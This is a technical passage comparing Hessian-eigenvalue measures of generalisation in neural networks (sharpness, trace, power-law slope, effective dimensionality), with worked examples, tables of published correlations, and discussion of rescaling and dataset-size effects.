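Sharpness (the largest eigenvalue), the trace (the sum of all of them) and the power-law slope s are three ways to reduce a spectrum to one number. A fourth is effective dimensionality,

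N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z),

where z is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. An eigenvalue far above z adds almost 1 to the sum and one far below z adds almost nothing, so N_eff is roughly the number of large eigenvalues.

Maddox and colleagues connect this formula to Bayesian linear regression, which starts with a prior distribution over the weights and narrows it as data arrive. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and every weight has prior variance 1/z. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the data reduce the variance by the fraction λ/(λ + z), from 1/z to 1/(λ + z). With z = 1 and λ = 9, the variance drops from 1 to 0.1, so the direction counts as 0.9 of a parameter determined by the data.

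Take two invented spectra with four eigenvalues each. Spectrum A follows 36/k² and spectrum B follows 30/k.

| Measure | A: 36, 9, 4, 2.25 | B: 30, 15, 10, 7.5 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 36 | 30 | B |
| Trace | 51.25 | 62.5 | A |
| Slope s | 2 | 1 | B |
| N_eff with z = 1 | 3.37 | 3.70 | A |

The effective dimensionality N_eff of spectrum A is 0.973 + 0.900 + 0.800 + 0.692 = 3.365. If lower values mean better generalisation, the network with spectrum B should generalise better judging by sharpness and slope, but the network with spectrum A should generalise better judging by trace and effective dimensionality.

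The measures also respond differently to scale. Doubling every eigenvalue doubles the sharpness and the trace but leaves the slope unchanged. When z is very small, N_eff is close to the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is 4 for both spectra, so doubling barely changes it. When z is much larger than the eigenvalues, N_eff is close to the trace divided by z, so it nearly doubles.

The slopes in the table are the exact exponents. With the smallest eigenvalue as the cutoff, the fitting formula from the power-law tests reduces to the average of ln(λᵢ/λ_c). Four eigenvalues are too few for this formula, so it underestimates the exponents, giving 1.18 for A and 0.59 for B. For an exact power law, it is about 6 per cent too low with 50 eigenvalues and about 0.4 per cent too low with 1,000.

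Eigenvalues that are exactly zero add nothing to the sharpness, the trace or N_eff, and are excluded from the slope fit. A network can therefore gain thousands of redundant parameters without changing any of the four measures.

### The slope and the power-law fit

Xie and colleagues trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 with eleven optimisers and proposed the slope as a predictor of test performance. They also found that the slope closely tracked the largest eigenvalue and the trace. The slope ranged from 1.03 for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum to 1.36 for RAdam, a variant of Adam. Under an exact power law, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1,260 times the thousandth for SGD with momentum and about 12,300 times the thousandth for RAdam.

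The eleven slopes fall into two groups. Adam and four close relatives have slopes between 1.24 and 1.36, and the other six optimisers have slopes between 1.03 and 1.11. Each slope has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, so the differences within the lower group are barely measurable. A correlation with test performance across all eleven could therefore come mostly from the difference between the two groups. Step size, which affects curvature, also differed greatly between the groups. It was 0.001 for Adam and its relatives and mostly 0.1 or 1 for the others.

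The slope also rose with batch size on MNIST, from 1.01 at 128 examples to 1.12 at 512 and 1.19 at 640. At larger batch sizes the power law disappears, so there is no slope to report. Xie and colleagues interpret the rise as large batches finding sharper minima, which are commonly thought to generalise badly.

Xie and colleagues write that trained networks whose spectra do not follow a power law usually generalise poorly. Their results with wrong labels fit this rule only loosely, because a spectrum closer to a power law did not always go with better generalisation. LeNet's spectrum was much closer to a power law with fully shuffled labels, where the network cannot beat chance on new images, than with 40 per cent of the labels wrong, where it can still learn something about digits.

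Tang and colleagues make the claim for language models more strongly in one version of their abstract than in another. In the conference proceedings, they write that a model's power-law structure can "effectively predict generalization during training", and they call the usual sharpness measures, which often work well on convolutional networks, "nearly useless". On ByteDance's website, they write that the structure can often predict generalisation "in some occasions" and that sharpness measures "largely fail". The more cautious wording seems safer to rely on. Granziol and Juarev add that the evidence covers only language models with fewer than a billion parameters.

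Predicting generalisation during training is also easier than choosing between finished models. Within a single run, the loss on new text usually falls as training proceeds, so any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with that loss. A useful predictor should do better than the step count or the training loss, and should rank models that differ in architecture or data.

Zhang, Sun and Liu find that existing sharpness measures correlate less well with generalisation than expected and sometimes contradict it. They argue that the unevenness of the spectrum matters more than its average or maximum. In the example above, spectrum A is more uneven, so a measure of unevenness would probably agree with the slope rather than the trace.

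### Effective dimensionality and double descent

Maddox and colleagues tested effective dimensionality (N_eff) on networks that show double descent. They trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and computed N_eff from 100 Hessian eigenvalues, using only the training data. Among networks wide enough to reach a low training loss, N_eff and test loss both fell as width increased. N_eff was high near the point where a network can only just fit its data. They attribute this to a fit that depends on precise parameter values, and argue that wider networks have more room for flatter solutions.

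They also trained convolutional networks of many widths and depths on the same images. Wide, shallow networks had a high N_eff and a high test loss, and both were lower in deeper networks. Networks with the same number of parameters could differ widely in both, so N_eff contained information that the parameter count did not.

To compare N_eff with other measures, they calculated Pearson correlations among networks with a training loss below 0.1:

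| Measure | ResNet18 widths: test loss | ResNet18 widths: test error | Widths and depths: test loss | Widths and depths: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N_eff | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Random-perturbation flatness | −0.84 | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.79 |
| The same, scaled by weight size | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

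The random-perturbation measure is 1/σ², where σ is the largest amount of random noise in the weights that raises the training error by no more than 0.1. Its correlations have the wrong sign because the measure grows with network size. Noise of size σ on each of p parameters moves the weights by about σ√p, so a larger network tolerates less noise per parameter even if its minimum is no sharper overall.

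The path-norm is computed without curvature, by squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of ones and taking the square root of the summed outputs. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (2026) says that norm-based measures rest on the hypothesis that networks with smaller weights generalise better. The logarithm of the path-norm did about as well as N_eff, so these correlations do not show that the spectrum contains any information that the weights alone do not. Maddox and colleagues prefer N_eff because it is easier to interpret and, in their experience, less sensitive to experimental details.

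The ResNet18 comparison is also a fairly weak test. Past the threshold, the test loss falls steadily with width, so any measure that does the same would score well. A measure is less likely to score well by chance in the comparison across widths and depths.

The choice of 100 eigenvalues also matters because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and trained classifiers often have about one outlier eigenvalue per class. N_eff in these experiments may therefore mostly reflect the size of the class outliers relative to z, rather than the number of directions the data determine. Gamba and colleagues found that the trace also peaks near the threshold in ResNet18s on the same dataset, so the link with double descent is not unique to N_eff.

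In linear regression, the formula does not produce a second descent, because N_eff cannot fall as features are added. The nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX are the same as those of XXᵀ, which is a sum with one term per feature. Each added feature adds a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so no eigenvalue of the sum can fall. With 200 examples, independent features of variance 1 and z = 1, N_eff is about 186 at p = 200 and almost 200 at p = 800. Over the same range, the error due to noise falls from its peak to 0.33σ².

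Maddox and colleagues nonetheless report that N_eff mirrors double descent in a linear model with 200 examples, 20 informative features and a growing number of pure-noise features. This can happen only if the feature scale or the constant z changes with p, or if they applied the formula to a different matrix. This argument does not rule out their results for deep networks, where training can lower the curvature as the width grows.

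### The rescaling objection

All four measures depend on how a network represents its function, not only on the function itself. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit this objection to Dinh and colleagues (2017). The two-parameter network, whose output is ab times the input, is an example. At any perfect fit, ab = 1 and the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue is a² + b². This eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1, and 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise identically. But the second has about 50 times the sharpness and trace of the first, and with z = 1, N_eff is 0.67 for the first and 0.99 for the second.

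Changing the overall scale of the spectrum does not affect the slope, but this kind of rescaling can. Suppose two such units, each with its own input, have weights (2, 2) and (1, 1). The eigenvalues are 8 and 2, a ratio of 4, so the slope between the first and second is 2. Rescaling the first unit to (20, 0.2) leaves the function unchanged but raises the unit's eigenvalue to 400.04. The ratio is then 200 and the slope is 7.6. The same rescaling is possible for every hidden unit in a ReLU network.

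One reply is that training does not reach every possible rescaling. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/0.1 = 20, so it would not stay at a = 10 and b = 0.1. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that N_eff is not invariant, and they compare only networks with the same parameterisation. These points make artificial counterexamples less relevant, but two optimisers can still produce differently balanced weights in the same architecture.

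Another reply is to use a different measure of sharpness. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much the loss can rise when each weight moves by an amount proportional to its own size. Near a minimum, the largest rise for small movements is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. For the two-parameter network, every entry of that matrix is 1 at any perfect fit, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

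Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, multiplying its last layer by a large constant pushes the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed adaptive sharpness after dividing the network's K class scores by their standard deviation.

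### Large comparisons of trained networks

With the rescaling problem mostly fixed, Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in modern networks. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if sharpness and test error put every pair of networks in the same order and −1 if they always disagree. A value of 0.30 means the two order 65 per cent of pairs the same way.

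| Networks | Number | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | augmentation, weight decay, dropout, step size | near zero or negative |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | step size, epochs, augmentation and others | no useful link on ImageNet, negative on altered image sets |
| BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 50 | random seed only | at most 0.04 |
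| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | step size, augmentation, training method | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on output scaling |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | as for ResNet-18 | as low as −0.68 |

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and BERT is a language model. The BERT result is the most striking, because the networks' errors on one of the harder test sets ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, yet sharpness did not predict which networks were better.

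Earlier studies, mostly on small image datasets, had found strong positive correlations between sharpness and test error. The ImageNet results may differ because those networks had not reached a near-zero training error, so the measure picked up the gradient as well as the curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore kept only the CIFAR-10 networks with a training error of at most 1 per cent. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets with the same data augmentation, but the correlation did not hold across groups. Vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within a group, and networks with the same test error could differ tenfold in sharpness.

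One explanation is that sharpness mainly tracks the step size. Training with larger steps ends in flatter regions, as the 2/η limit on sharpness would suggest, where η is the step size. Large steps often help generalisation when a ResNet is trained from random weights. When CLIP is fine-tuned, however, they damage the robust features that the model learned from its much larger original dataset, so the flattest networks do worst on altered images. Whether flatter networks generalise better therefore depends on whether large steps help.

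The results are strong evidence against sharpness as a general predictor of generalisation, but they do not show whether the other measures predict it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested twelve definitions of sharpness, including average-case versions related to the trace, but did not test the slope or effective dimensionality.

A solvable model suggests that no single measure could work for all data. In a diagonal linear network, the weight on input i is βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are parameters. With a suitable rescaling, the average-case sharpness at a perfect fit is the sum of the |βᵢ| and the worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. Between β = (4, 0, 0, 0) and β = (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), average-case sharpness is lower for the first (4 against 6), while worst-case sharpness is lower for the second (1.5 against 4). The average case is the better guide if the true rule uses one input,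 and the worst case is better if it uses all four equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a rule that ignored 90 per cent of its 200 inputs. Even the better-suited measure had a rank correlation with test loss of only about 0.8.

In ordinary linear regression, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so a model fitted to true labels and one fitted to random labels for the same inputs have exactly the same spectrum. With more parameters than examples, both also fit the training data perfectly. No measure computed from the eigenvalues alone can distinguish them, although the first may predict new data well and the second cannot. In a neural network, training makes the spectrum depend on the labels, so it may carry some information about generalisation, but how much depends on the network and the data.

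### More data can mean sharper minima

Changing the number of training examples changes the loss surface, so Andriushchenko and colleagues excluded such comparisons. Fan and colleagues deliberately made them, training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets. They then measured the volume of the basin around each solution, the region where the training loss stays below 0.1. They moved away from the trained weights in 500 random directions, recorded the distance r at which the loss crossed the threshold, and estimated the volume from the average of r^p.

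The volume is related to the trace of the Hessian, though it is not itself an eigenvalue. Along a random direction, the loss at distance r rises by about ½r² times the average eigenvalue, which is the trace divided by p. Fan and colleagues scaled each direction to the size of the network's weights, so the volume is closer to a rescaled trace than to the sharpness.

Fan and colleagues first compared all the networks on the loss surface of the same 60 MNIST images. Networks trained on only those images occupied much larger basins than networks trained on all 60,000. Both fitted the 60 images, but the networks trained on 60 images reached a test accuracy of 67.5 per cent, while those trained on the full set reached 97.7 per cent. The sharper solution found with the full set also exists on the small dataset's surface, but Fan and colleagues argue that training on 60 images does not find it because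 its basin is so much smaller.

When each network was measured on its own training set, the largest distance r shrank as a power of the training-set size N on the image datasets. The exponent was −0.18 for a fully connected network on MNIST and −0.34 for one on CIFAR-10, so a thousand times more data reduces r to about 28 per cent of its value on MNIST and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. If the loss is roughly quadratic out to the threshold, the curvature along those directions rises about 13-fold on MNIST and 110-fold on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 19.7 to 52.8 per cent over the same range.

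Equally sharp networks can generalise differently, because basins shrink both when a network trains on more correct data and when it memorises wrong labels. When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to 6,000 MNIST and 5,000 CIFAR-10 examples, the resulting solutions had smaller basins and generalised worse. Adding about 3 per cent was usually enough to show the effect.

With the data fixed, larger basins again mostly went with better test accuracy. Smaller batches increased both, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the worst loss in a neighbourhood of the weights. There was one clear exception, in networks learning modular arithmetic (addition and similar operations with a remainder). When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, these networks grokked. Their test accuracy rose sharply while the training loss hardly changed, even though the solution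 became sharper and its basin shrank.

Increasing the training-set size N does not always change the curvature in the same direction either. Annesi and colleagues found that the average eigenvalue fell along with the test error as N grew in the regression version of the tree committee machine. Fan and colleagues found no power law in N on a two-dimensional spiral dataset or on modular arithmetic, and networks trained on larger datasets sometimes had larger basins.

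The other measures have the same problem. Maddox and colleagues found that the N_eff of the Hessian rises with the number of training examples, both in a linear model with 200 features and in a small tanh network. In the Bayesian formula the loss is a sum over examples, so ten times as much data multiplies the eigenvalues by about ten. For spectrum A, this raises N_eff from 3.37 to 3.92. Choosing the model with the lower N_eff would then favour the one trained on less data.

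The fitted slope shows no clear trend with dataset size. For LeNet on MNIST, it stayed between 0.89 and 1.01 as the training set grew from 800 to 60,000 examples, although the test error should have fallen throughout.

A study that pools networks trained on different amounts of data can therefore find that flatter minima generalise better, worse or about the same, depending on how much of the variation comes from N. Using the ratio p/NK does not remove this ambiguity, because widening a network past the interpolation threshold raises the ratio and adding data lowers it, yet both usually reduce test error. In the experiments above, widening also lowered N_eff, while extra data made the minima sharper.
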